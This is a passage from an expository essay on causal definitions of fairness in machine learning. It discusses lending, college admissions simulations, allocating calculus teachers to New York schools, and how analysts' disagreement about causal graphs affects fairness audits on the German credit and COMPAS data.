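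In all three worlds, the prediction with parity has an average squared error 30.25 lower than the perfect prediction of recorded scores. The error is larger overall in the third world, which might make an analyst suspicious, but Leininger and colleagues say they care more about the trend than the level. Their test uses the AUC instead of squared error, so the figures would differ, but it has the same weakness because it looks for an improvement that equal groups tend to produce.

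Other results support the worry that an analyst can eliminate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy without finding the right ideal world. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that, with no resolving variables, fairadapt achieves demographic parity even if its assumption about ranks is false. Dutta and colleagues prove that, in their setting, there is always an ideal distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate, and that there may be several.

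In the Wisconsin data, 70.2% of Black applicants and 62.9% of White applicants originally had a high debt ratio. Warping lowered the Black figure to 62.9%, but fairadapt lowered it only to 66.5%, which left about half of the gap. The two methods therefore give different estimates of how many Black applicants would have a high debt ratio in a fair world, yet both passed the test.

### Approval is not repayment

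The outcome in the simulation was the risk that a borrower wouldn't repay, while the outcome in the Wisconsin study was whether the lender approved the loan. This difference is large for a lender, though Leininger and colleagues call it slight in a footnote.

Suppose a lender earns $10,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $60,000 when a borrower defaults. The lender has refused two Black applicants. The first has a 95% chance of repaying, and a loan officer turned her down because of her race. The second has an 80% chance of repaying, because discrimination has left her family with little to fall back on if she loses her job. In a fair world, her chance would also be 95%.

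An adjustment may turn both refusals into approvals, and the two women then look the same in the fair data. But lending to the first earns an average of $6,500, while lending to the second loses an average of $4,000. Removing race from a past decision was enough for the first woman. Lending to the second would be sound only if race had not affected her ability to repay, and editing the records doesn't undo that effect. The adjustment may lower her debt ratio in the data, but she still has to make payments on her real debts.

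If the government shared the burden, as Silva suggests, by guaranteeing her loan, it would need an accurate forecast of her repayment in the observed world to set the size of the guarantee.

The adjusted approvals are more useful for assessing past decisions. A regulator could use them to estimate how many approvals Black applicants in Wisconsin lost because of their race. The estimate would be about 840, provided that the graph is right and every effect of race on approval is unacceptable.

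A lender deciding on new applications should measure accuracy by repayment, but its records show repayment only for the people it approved. *How to be fair?* (2024) distinguishes this problem, *selection bias*, from *label bias*, where the right people are in the data but some of their recorded outcomes are wrong. An analyst can still correctly measure the gap between the groups' predictions under label bias, but under selection bias the gap in the data may differ from the gap among all applicants. To address this, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay, though it would bear the cost of the defaults.

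## College admissions and school resources: acting in the observed world

Anyone choosing a policy has to predict how it will affect people in the world as it is, but most causal definitions of fairness restrict decisions without accounting for their effects. For example, a lender may offer a borrower the loan she would have been offered in a fair world, and still leave her worse off because she can't repay it.

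In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) worked out what would happen if a college followed causal definitions of fairness when admitting students. They sort the definitions into two families. One contains counterfactual fairness and its path-specific version, both of which involve a hypothetical change to an applicant's race.

The other family keeps the applicant's race and changes the college's decision. Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether she would graduate if the college admitted her, and Y(0) is whether she would graduate from some other college if this one turned her down.

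- *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each race among those who wouldn't.
- *Counterfactual predictive parity* requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated if admitted.
- *Conditional principal fairness* requires equal admission rates among applicants who have the same Y(0) and Y(1), and who are also alike in whatever other features the analyst picks.

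These definitions require a good model of how admission affects a student in the observed world, but they don't require anyone to imagine a person of another race or a society without discrimination.

### A simulated college

The simulated college has 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group (A = 1) that has fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities E affect academic preparation M, and both affect the test score T:

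E = 1 − A + noise

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7 × noise.

Each noise term is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A student's chance of graduating rises with her preparation, and admission raises it a little further. The college sees only race and test score.

It values an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0).

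The number λ measures how much diversity matters compared with graduation. Members of the admissions committee may have different values of λ, as long as none is negative.

A policy is *Pareto dominated* if there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker considers at least as good and at least one considers better. It is *strongly* Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker considers better. In the simulation, each of the causal definitions led to a strongly dominated policy, so the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the target group.

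Counterfactual fairness has a particularly drastic result because it forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Nilforoshan and colleagues show the losses on a graph, so the figures below are our estimates of the loss from counterfactual fairness, based on their equations.

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 |
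| One cut-off score for everyone | 10,400 | 39,300 |
| Top half of each group by score | 16,700 | 38,500 |
| 20,000 places for the target group, filled by score | 20,000 | 37,700 |

Taking the top half of each group produces 25% more graduates than the lottery and admits no fewer people from the target group. The last policy does better than the lottery on both measures.

### How a fairness condition becomes a lottery

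Counterfactual fairness can require a lottery even though its definition doesn't mention one. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. If her race were different, her score might also be different, by an amount the college can't know. Counterfactual fairness requires her average chance of admission, over all the scores she might have had in the other group, to be 90% too. Since nobody's chance exceeds 90%, every one of those scores must carry a 90% chance.

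If she might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance of admission. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in her own group a 90% chance too. Since there are places for only half the applicants, everyone's chance has to fall to 50%.

The argument assumes that changing a person's race could result in any score at all. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that it fails if changing race shifts everyone's score by the same known amount, but they think this would be rare in practice.

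The paper's equations miss this exception by only one term, the interaction EM in the test-score equation. Moving a member of the target group into the other group raises E and M by 1 each. Without EM, this would raise every member's score by exactly 8 points, so the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the target group's cut-off 8 points lower. Because average scores would also differ by 8 points, the college would then admit the top half of each group, which is an efficient policy. With EM, the rise is 9 + E + M, which the college can't see, and only the lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness.

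The lottery also depends on the college lacking records of applicants' opportunities and preparation. With those records, it could satisfy counterfactual fairness by selecting on applicants' error terms, as the law school's Level 3 predictor does.

### The general theorem

The dominance result is more general than the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions are possible but have no real chance of occurring, like a dart landing on the exact centre of a dartboard.

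The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy admits people above a cut-off in each group. With two groups there are two cut-offs, and the number of places fixes one once the other is chosen. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for people who would graduate and one for people who wouldn't. The remaining cut-off can be set to meet one condition, but it will meet the other only by coincidence, and would no longer do so if the applicants changed slightly.

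Some assumptions exclude cases such as those where many applicants have exactly the same value to the college. The main result doesn't cover counterfactual predictive parity, which is less demanding. A separate result shows that it too leads to dominated policies if the target group has a lower average graduation rate and the chances of graduating follow a beta distribution, a common type of bell-like curve.

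The theorem doesn't show how much a college would lose. A policy counts as dominated even if the better one produces only one more graduate. The theorem also concerns exact fairness, whereas in practice people often accept a tolerance, as Nabi and Shpitser did with the COMPAS data. An efficient policy might fall within that tolerance. The theorem is therefore a good reason to calculate the loss from a fairness condition, but it doesn't justify assuming that the loss is large.

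### Whose preferences count?

The decision-makers in the theorem may disagree about diversity, but they must rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a committee where one member favours high scores and another favours students from poor families. It also doesn't cover someone who thinks it wrong for race to influence a decision, whatever the results. She could use the theorem to work out how much diversity and how many graduates would be lost by following her principle, but she may accept that loss.

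Applicants aren't among the decision-makers either, so a Pareto improvement can leave some of them worse off, even though people often take the term to mean that nobody loses. When the college gives up the lottery, a student with a low score loses an even chance of a place.

The utility function counts all graduates among the admitted students, including those who would have graduated anyway. In the simulation, admission helps most when a student's chance of graduating is near one half, and high scorers in the better-off group are usually well above that. By the same rough calculation as before, the lottery adds about 4,300 graduates across all colleges compared with admitting nobody, while admitting the top half of each group adds about 3,900. A government that paid for the places to produce more graduates would therefore prefer the lottery.

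The theorem still holds, because it would also apply if the committee valued applicants by how much admission helps them. Some other policy would then beat the lottery, but it would favour the applicants whom admission helps most rather than the highest scorers.

The policies that beat the lottery in the table also have a legal problem, because they use separate cut-offs for different races. American colleges generally haven't been able to do this since 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A single cut-off is lawful and produces many more graduates than the lottery, but it admits about 6,300 fewer people from the target group. Someone who valued admitting one more student from that group at more than about 1.35 graduates would prefer the lottery.

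Silva offers a possible defence of counterfactual fairness, though not in direct reply to the theorem. He treats it as a condition on predictions, and says that decisions based on those predictions can pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from some background. This defence is reasonable when the counterfactually fair predictions are informative. It doesn't help the simulated college because, by the same argument that led to the lottery, a counterfactually fair prediction computed from race and score alone would have to be the same for every applicant.

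*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) accepts that counterfactual fairness often forces decision-makers to ignore everything the protected attribute affects. It proposes judging the fairness of the utility function instead of restricting the policy. This shift is useful because the simulated college's most important choices were in its utility function.

### Does the just world tell us what to do?

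Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness conditions and look for the policy with the best expected consequences, including any preference for diversity in the utility function. They admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want. Their proposal also raises the older question in political philosophy of whether knowing what a just world would look like helps us act in an unjust one.

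In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls begins with *ideal theory*, which asks what principles would govern a just society if people complied with them and conditions were favourable. *Non-ideal theory*, which deals with actual injustice, comes afterwards, because Rawls believed we can't understand its problems systematically without ideal theory. His principles also have an order of priority, which gives some guidance about what to put right first. For example, a denial of basic liberties is more urgent than an unequal distribution of income.

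The philosopher A. John Simmons defended this order of work in his 2010 essay *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. He argued that we need to know our long-term goal because a reform that makes society more just today may get in the way of a larger improvement later, much as a climber who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak. For Simmons, a policy must also be politically possible, likely to work and morally permissible.

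Amartya Sen disagrees, arguing in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare two policies without knowing the perfect one, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. He also argues that knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank the alternatives. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. This example raises a difficulty for methods that choose the fair world nearest to the data, because the closer option may not be the better one.

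Charles Mills made a different complaint in his 2005 article *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*. He distinguishes a model of how something actually works from a model of how it would work if it were as it should be, which is close to the distinction between the two readings of a causal graph. He objects that philosophers who start with the second kind of model tend to leave out oppression altogether, and so say little about how it operates or how to end it. He thinks this omission serves the people who benefit from oppression.

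Elizabeth Anderson's 2010 book *The Imperative of Integration* starts from existing injustice. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* summarises her approach as looking for the mechanisms that cause a problem and asking who is responsible for changing them. She rejects the idea that institutions should ignore race now merely because a just society would have no reason to notice it.

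Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton applied this debate to algorithms in their 2020 paper *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They argue that much work on fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers say what kind of equality a fair system would have, measure how far a real system falls short, and adjust the algorithm to close the gap. Researchers who work this way can miss what produced the gap, who ought to deal with it, and whether the adjustment will help anyone.

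Sen seems right about the simulated college. Its committee can see that one policy beats the lottery on both graduation and diversity without agreeing on what a just society is. The committee does need to decide what it values, but that takes much less than agreeing on a complete ideal. Simmons's argument is stronger when the choice is the first of many, because a small early gain could lead away from the ideal.

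### Meeting only some of the conditions

A result in economics explains why copying one feature of an ideal world can backfire. In a 1956 paper on the *theory of the second best*, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy that reaches its best state when several conditions hold together. They showed that if one of the conditions cannot hold, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others, and satisfying one more of them may make things worse.

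Suppose a just college would use a test that measures everyone's preparation accurately, with one pass mark for all. The actual test understates the target group's preparation by 8 points, so the college adds 8 points to that group's scores. The pass mark is 55. An applicant from the target group whose preparation deserves a 60 scores 52, which the college raises to 60, and she is admitted.

The college stops adding points for race after someone objects that a just college wouldn't do so. Her score of 52 is no longer enough to get in, while an applicant from the other group whose preparation deserves a 56 is still admitted. The college now violates only one of the two conditions instead of both, but it has started to turn away applicants who are better prepared than some it admits.

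Moving towards an ideal can also improve things. If the test had been accurate all along, dropping the extra points would have been an improvement by the same standard. The college has to find out what the test measures to tell which case it is in, and a model of a just college does not contain that information.

In the simulation, the effect of requiring counterfactual fairness also depends on whether the world is fair. If race had no effect on anyone's opportunities, changing an applicant's race would not change her score, and the college could meet the condition with an ordinary cut-off. The condition stops the college from using scores only in the unfair world, where race affects opportunities and, through them, scores.

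### Calculus teachers for New York schools

A decision-maker can also try to change the conditions that hold people back. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) points out that if an analyst could delete the effect of race on an outcome, there would be no problem left to solve. A real policy can rarely do that, but it can change some of the inputs to the equations, and the analyst can then use the equations to predict what will happen. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) also targets disparities that exist before any algorithm makes a decision.

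Their example uses data on 345 public high schools in New York City. They imagine that the US Department of Education can pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of them. The aim is to raise the share of students who take the SAT or ACT, the exams for entering college. Let z be the list of choices, with zᵢ = 1 if school i gets a teacher and 0 if it doesn't. The model says that the expected share of students at school i who take an exam is

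αᵢ × (closeness of the nearest funded calculus class)
+ βᵢ × (closeness of the nearest school with other advanced classes)
+ γᵢ × (number of counsellors) + θᵢ.

Closeness is 1 divided by distance. The four weights depend on the racial make-up of the school's students, so the same teacher may do more good at one school than at another.

The first two terms allow for spillovers, because students sometimes take classes at a nearby school. The model includes only a small set of nearby schools, and only the closest class counts. If a school already has a funded class one kilometre away, another one two kilometres away adds nothing for its students. The calculation therefore favours spreading teachers around the city.

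The objective is to choose z to maximize the sum of the expected shares over all schools, with no more than 25 teachers. This sum gives a school with 300 students as much weight as one with 3,000, so maximizing it isn't quite the same as maximizing the number of students who take an exam.

Maximising the objective alone can favour people who are already better off. In a simplified housing example, a subsidy to move to a neighbourhood with good transport raises a person's income over ten years by $150,000 if they belong to the majority and by $100,000 if they belong to a minority that suffers discrimination. If there is money for only one subsidy, maximising total income means giving it to the majority applicant, who gains more because other people treat him better.

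Kusner and colleagues therefore limit what they call *counterfactual privilege*. For every school i and every alternative racial make-up a′, the allocation has to satisfy

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z)] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z)] < τ.

The first term is the school's expected result given its students' actual races, and the second is its expected result if all its students were, say, Black. Both use the evidence available about the school. The difference is how much the school gains from its racial make-up, and τ is the largest gain allowed.

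In the housing example, the majority applicant's privilege with the subsidy is $50,000. If the limit τ is below that amount, he cannot receive the subsidy, so it goes to the minority applicant. Total income is then $50,000 lower than it would be without the limit.

The limit applies in only one direction, so a school that would do better with students of another race doesn't violate it, however large the difference. A limit on the absolute difference would have penalised already disadvantaged schools.

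This is an attribute change, since it gives a school different students but keeps the observed-world equations. The ideal comes from the decision that advantages due to race should be small. The researchers calculate privilege without using any recorded features that race affects, except the outcome, so that they can avoid equations that no experiment could check.

### What the limit did

In the 2018 version of the study, which labelled each school by its largest racial group, the policy without a limit gave all 25 teachers to majority-White schools. Under a strict limit of τ = 0.046, the teachers went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools instead, some of them in poor areas such as the North Bronx. As the limit loosened, majority-White schools began to receive teachers again.

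In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (2019), Kusner, Russell and colleagues repeated the analysis with the actual proportions of Black, Hispanic and White students at each school. This time, the unlimited policy gave two of the 25 teachers to schools without a White majority. The pattern under the limit was similar. They do not suggest a single correct τ, and the earlier paper recommends showing policymakers results for a range of values.

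The case for the limit is strongest if calculus teachers do more for majority-White schools, as the model estimates. That estimate comes from comparing existing schools. Schools with calculus may also have students with richer parents or more students who already plan to go to college, and the model includes neither factor. If such differences explain the result, the unlimited policy would be wasteful even by its own standard. The calculation also assumes that no school in the city offers calculus to begin with, so it is more an illustration of a method than advice for New York.

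A limit on privilege can't help if the available policy can't reduce privilege. Suppose being in the majority adds 1 to a person's outcome, and a subsidy adds 1 to the outcome of whoever gets it, regardless of group. Then no way of distributing the subsidy will bring anyone's privilege below 1. According to the 2018 paper, this calls for a better policy rather than a better algorithm.

### Steering later data towards fairness

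*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* distinguishes working *against* the process that generates data from working *with* it. Working against it means identifying unfair effects and keeping them out of a prediction, which is possible when the analyst controls the prediction. Working with it means accepting that decision-makers control only part of the process, and asking how their decisions will change the rest over time. For example, hiring a calculus teacher this year may change who goes to college, and so change the records used to make decisions in ten years.

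Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, turn this into a model of repeated credit applications. Everyone has a hidden *tier* H between 0 and 1, which stands for their social and economic position. It is also their chance of repaying a loan. After each round it changes to

H × [1 + α_D(2D − 1) + α_Y(2Y − 1)],

with a maximum of 1. D is 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses, and Y is 1 if the person repays, or would have repaid. The two α's say how much each of these matters.

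The goal is for people's tiers to be statistically independent of their protected attribute after some number of rounds. This independence is a feature of a just world, but the rest of the model is supposed to describe the observed world.

Suppose, for illustration, that α_D is 0.1, α_Y is 0.2, and everyone in a disadvantaged group starts with a tier of 0.3 and everyone else with 0.6. The average tiers after one round are as follows.

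| The bank lends to | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the round) | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Everyone | 0.306 | 0.684 | 0.378 |
| Nobody | 0.246 | 0.564 | 0.318 |
| The disadvantaged group only | 0.306 | 0.564 | 0.258 |

Treating everyone alike widens the gap, and even the most one-sided policy closes only a small part of it. Tang and colleagues prove that a single round of decisions can't in general reach the goal. They also find that a round of counterfactually fair decisions may bring the groups closer together but isn't guaranteed to.

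The last row shows why Simmons wanted more than an effective route. Refusing every applicant from one group is direct discrimination, and most of the reduction in the gap comes from making those people worse off. A policy can satisfy independence between tier and group either by raising one group or by lowering the other. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about a policy that would end unfairness by crashing the economy until everyone's income was zero.

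The predictions are only as accurate as the equation for the tier, which nobody can observe directly. Because the changes are proportional, the same treatment adds more to a high tier than to a low one. If a loan added a fixed amount instead, lending to everyone would widen the gap less.

The model also assumes that a loan never leaves an applicant worse off than a refusal. Someone with a tier of 0.3 who borrows and defaults drops to 0.27, but she would have dropped to 0.21 if the bank had refused her. A borrower who loses her home would probably have been better off if refused. If that happened often enough in the disadvantaged group, a bank that lent to them to close the gap would widen it.

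## German credit data: when analysts disagree about the causal model

A bank that expects loans to help every borrower will choose a different policy from one that expects some borrowers to lose their homes. Two people at the same bank can have these different expectations about the same applicants, and it isn't always clear whether they disagree about the facts or about what would be fair.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception*, describe each person's view as a separate structural causal model. In one example, a college's software leaves an applicant's case undecided. Two admissions officers see the same grades and test results but draw different conclusions from them, so one admits the applicant and the other doesn't. Alvarez then tried the idea on loan data in *Implementing Causal Perception*.

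### Two loan officers and one arrow

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 borrowers, each classed as a good or bad credit risk. Alvarez took his causal graph from *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018). The graph's variables are gender, age, finances (checking account, savings and housing), the size and length of the loan, and the outcome. In the graph, gender affects the outcome directly and through finances.

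The two loan officers are computer models that Alvarez fitted to the same 700 borrowers and tested on the other 300. One uses this graph, and the other uses the same graph without the direct arrow from gender to the outcome. He compared their results for a hypothetical case in four steps.

1. Choose a hypothetical, such as every applicant being a woman.
2. For questions about individuals, use each officer's model to infer the applicants' background factors. Skip this step for questions about average effects.
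3. Set gender to the chosen value in both models and recalculate each applicant's probability of being a good risk.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and say that the officers disagree if it exceeds a threshold.

He also compared their decisions about the applicants as they are. If each officer approves everyone with a probability of at least 70%, the results are as follows.

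| Officer's model | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the direct arrow | 24% | 83.3% | −0.594 |
| Without it | 43.8% | 60.8% | −0.170 |

The officers make different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants, or 21.7%.

Predictive accuracy hardly helps in choosing between the two models. The AUC is 0.563 with the arrow and 0.555 without it, so both do little better than guessing. The arrow's estimated weight is 0.383, which means being a man multiplies the odds of being a good risk by about 1.5. But the 95% confidence interval for this multiplier runs from just over 1 to about 2.1, so the direct effect could be large or almost nothing.

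A modest effect produces such a large gap partly because of the cut-off. Many predictions lie close to 70%, the share of good risks in the data, so a small shift moves many people across the cut-off. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and the sample contains a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank really had, so the 70% figure is lower than the bank's actual share of good risks.

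The corrected version also shows that the gender variable in the original data combines sex with marital status. It uses the same code for single men and for women who weren't single, so nobody can tell the sex of a borrower with that code. The experiment still shows how much one arrow can matter, but it is poor evidence about how gender affected credit in Germany.

### How far apart are the officers?

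Whether the officers disagree about the hypotheticals depends on how we measure the distance between their distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* reflects how far we would have to move one officer's probabilities to match the other's. *Total variation* is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. The third measure is *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which Nabi and Shpitser used to find the nearest fair world. Each figure below is the average of the results for making everyone a woman and making everyone a man.

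| Type of hypothetical | Wasserstein | Kullback-Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effects | 0.039 | 0.591 | 0.428 |
| Individual counterfactuals | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.222 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the officers agree in both rows under the Wasserstein distance, disagree in both under total variation, and disagree only in the first under Kullback-Leibler divergence. They disagree on every measure at a threshold of 0.03 and agree on every measure at 0.6.

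A second experiment, in which the officers disagreed about a direct effect of age, shows why the measures differ. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.037, but total variation reached its maximum of 1. Each officer's probabilities were so tightly clustered that the two sets didn't overlap, even though they were only a few percentage points apart.

Total variation is also hard to estimate from 300 people. Alvarez sorted the probabilities into 50 bins, and two independent samples of 300 from the same distribution would typically differ by about 0.2 on this measure, so the 0.222 in the table may be largely noise. He recommends reporting all three distances and trying a range of thresholds. This is sensible, but a lender would probably learn more from the 65 applicants whose decisions change.

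### What exactly do they disagree about?

Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish disagreement about which arrows exist from disagreement about how strong they are. To study disagreement about strength, Alvarez gave the second officer a model that keeps the direct arrow but sets its weight to 0.003, two standard errors below the estimate.

Giving the arrow a tiny weight is almost the same as removing it, but the results differ. With the tiny weight, the officers' average-effect predictions are 0.079 apart when everyone is a man and identical when everyone is a woman. With no arrow, they are 0.026 apart for men and 0.052 for women. Shrinking the weight without refitting the model brings men down to the women's level, while removing the arrow and refitting puts both at a level in between.

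Disagreements about whether an arrow exists or how strong it is are about facts. Four times as many records would roughly halve the uncertainty about the arrow's strength, but a hidden common cause could still mislead both officers.

The officers could also agree on every equation but disagree about which effects a lender may use. Chiappa and Gillam treat the direct effect of gender and its effect through finances as unfair, and so does *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020). Another lender might think it fair to consider savings, and nobody could use repayment records to show that either view is wrong.

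In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) list this kind of dispute alongside disputes about arrows and hidden variables. Their example is a strict meritocrat who thinks that a student's hours of study should stay the same when we imagine the student as a member of another race. They suggest building a separate model for this person and omitting the chosen arrows when calculating counterfactuals. That works as a calculation, but a later reader can't tell whether the model's author left out an arrow because they think the effect doesn't exist or because they think it is acceptable.

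### Leaving out an arrow because it is unfair

People who prefer the second officer's model on moral grounds risk presenting what they wish were true of the world as a belief about the data if they then use the model to explain the records.

In the savings example, the true equations are X = U − 4A and Y = 2X − 3A. Suppose the groups are the same size and U has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2 in each. An analyst who dislikes the 3-point penalty leaves A out of the score equation and refits it to the records. The best fit is Y = 2.5X − 5.5. This overstates the effect of savings, because people with low savings are more likely to have received the penalty.

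| Score | Applicant (savings of 6) | Neighbour (savings of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 9 | 20 |
| Full model with the direct effect removed | 12 | 20 |
| Arrow left out before fitting | 9.5 | 19.5 |

The analyst wanted to help the applicant but has raised her score by only half a point. In the new model, 10 of the 11 points of the gap come through savings, when the true figure is 8, and none come from direct discrimination. To calculate what would happen without the penalty, the analyst first has to estimate it, which requires including the arrow in the model.

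Alvarez found something similar when he used a more flexible outcome equation. Changing everyone's gender then shifted the predictions by 0.111 in the model without the direct arrow and by 0.077 in the model with it. The flexible equation had partly recovered gender from the other variables.

An officer who objects to the arrow from gender to the outcome may also be mistaking it for discrimination by the bank. The outcome in the German data is whether the borrower kept to the loan contract, so the arrow doesn't mean that the bank treated women worse. It may reflect something missing from the graph, such as income. Discrimination by the bank would be an arrow from gender to the bank's decision, and the officer can oppose that without denying that men and women repaid at different rates.

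Chiappa and Gillam keep the arrow in the model but remove its influence from the prediction. They infer the background factors behind each applicant's finances, then recalculate the finances and the prediction with gender set to a baseline value along the unfair paths. On 300 test cases from the German data, accuracy was 76% with and without this correction. The correction may reduce accuracy on other datasets, but it doesn't require anyone to pretend that an effect is absent.

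### Being roughly fair under every model

If analysts disagree about facts, a lender can look for predictions that are fair whichever model is right. But requiring exact fairness under every model is too strict. The two savings models from the first section differ on which members of group 1 would have saved 8 in group 0 and which would have saved 12, so a predictor that is counterfactually fair under both has to give everyone the same prediction.

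Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, ε. Under each model, changing a person's attribute must change their prediction by no more than ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a tolerance of 1 point, the savings predictor could predict 0 for members of group 0 with savings of 8, 1 for everyone in group 1, and 2 for members of group 0 with savings of 12. To train such a predictor, they add a penalty for unfairness under each model to the usual penalty for errors, and use the smallest unfairness penalty that meets the requirement.

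They tried this on COMPAS data with two causal models, one of which had extra arrows. Even under strict requirements, the classifiers predicted reoffending better than a constant guess, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as the tolerance grew. A simple linear classifier did as well as a neural network when the tolerance ε was at least 0.13 and δ was 0.5. But a δ of 0.5 is very lenient, since it allows a defendant's prediction to change by more than the tolerance half the time.

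A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, objected that the method needs a list of models with every equation specified, which analysts rarely have. The method also wouldn't help the two loan officers. Their models have the same equations for finances and loan terms and differ only in the equation for the outcome. Changing an applicant's gender therefore has the same effect in both models on the information a separate predictor would use, so the method would impose the same requirement twice.

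### Averaging over uncertain graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) use a causal discovery algorithm to generate the models. They run it on many resamples of the data and collect every graph that fits its results and the analyst's restrictions. For each graph, they calculate how many of a classifier's decisions would change if the protected attribute changed. They then report the average and an interval.

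One simulation counted the members of one group whom a classifier rejected but would have accepted as members of the other group.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Group membership comes before the other variables | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| No arrow from group membership to the first variable | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The interval in the first row is wide because in some of the graphs other variables cause group membership, so changing a person's group has little or no effect on those variables. The last row is more worrying because forbidding one arrow makes the classifier look fair, with a narrow interval. An analyst who forbids an arrow because the effect it represents would be unjust gets a result that looks precise but depends entirely on that choice.

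The method is more convincing when the restriction is a plain fact. For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues required race, age and sex to come before a defendant's record. A random forest that didn't use race as an input predicted that some White defendants would not reoffend. About 42% of those predictions would have changed if the defendants had been Black (interval 41.7% to 42.3%).

This interval covers uncertainty about the graph but not about individuals, because the calculation assumes that a defendant's error terms would stay the same if his race changed. The law school's Level 3 model makes the same assumption.

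### Bounding what the data leave open

Several sets of equations can fit the same graph and the same data, as Loftus and colleagues showed with their reversed percentiles. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) therefore searches for the range of answers the data allow. It samples many combinations of equations and background factors that fit the records, and calculates the effect of interest for each. The search is manageable when every variable has only a few values. For example, with four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values for each background factor are enough to represent any model.

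Applied to COMPAS scores above 5, the method gave these 95% intervals:

- Being over 30 instead of under 30 changes the chance of a high score directly by between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points.
- Being male changes it through the charge and prior record by between −5.8 and +17.4 points.
- Hidden common causes of race and the score account for a gap of between 23.5 and 27.7 points between Black defendants and others.

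The second interval leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. The last interval is narrow because the graph has no path of arrows from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by assumption, and the score counts as counterfactually fair. Nabi and Shpitser used a graph with a direct arrow from race and called the same scores severely discriminatory. The interval doesn't account for this disagreement about the graph. The method can combine several graphs by giving them equal weight, but this study used only one for each attribute.

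A 95% interval isn't a guarantee, because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of the sampled answers. Where several models fit the data equally well, the interval's position also depends on how the method samples those models. An auditor who needs the worst case should look at the most extreme sampled answers.

### Can these methods combine a description with an ideal?

Suppose an auditor is unsure which of two models produced the bank's records. One is the usual savings model, in which the direct penalty is 3 points. In the other, Y = 1.5X + 5 − 5A, so savings matter less and the direct penalty is 5 points. Both give the applicant a score of 9 and the neighbour a score of 20. The auditor is also considering two ideals, one without the direct effect of group membership and one without any effect of it.

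| Applicant's score | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 9 | 9 |
| No direct effect | 12 | 14 |
| No effect of group membership | 20 | 20 |

Averaging across a row makes sense because the weights are probabilities, which better evidence could change. If the auditor thinks the two models are equally likely, the applicant's expected score without the direct effect is 13.

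Averaging down a column has no clear meaning. The average of 9 and 20 is 14.5, but 14.5 doesn't measure how reliably the applicant will repay, and neither ideal gives her that score. The auditor also can't weight the rows by how likely they are to be true, because an ideal, unlike a description, isn't meant to explain the records.

A lender might reply that the weights show how much it cares about each world. It may well want a compromise between avoiding losses and making up for discrimination. But, like the court with its risk scores, it would do better to make that choice openly, because someone may mistake a score of 14.5 for a forecast.

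Adding an ideal to the other methods causes similar problems. If Valério and colleagues' auditor averaged the 57.9% from the simulation with a 0% from an ideal world where group membership affects nothing, the result would be about 29%. Extending the interval to include the ideal would give a range of 0% to 66.7%, wrongly suggesting that the classifier could be fair given the records. Russell and colleagues' method is safer because a predictor has to satisfy every model separately. But in a strict ideal, changing someone's group changes nothing else about them, so the ideal adds no requirement for a predictor that ignores group membership.

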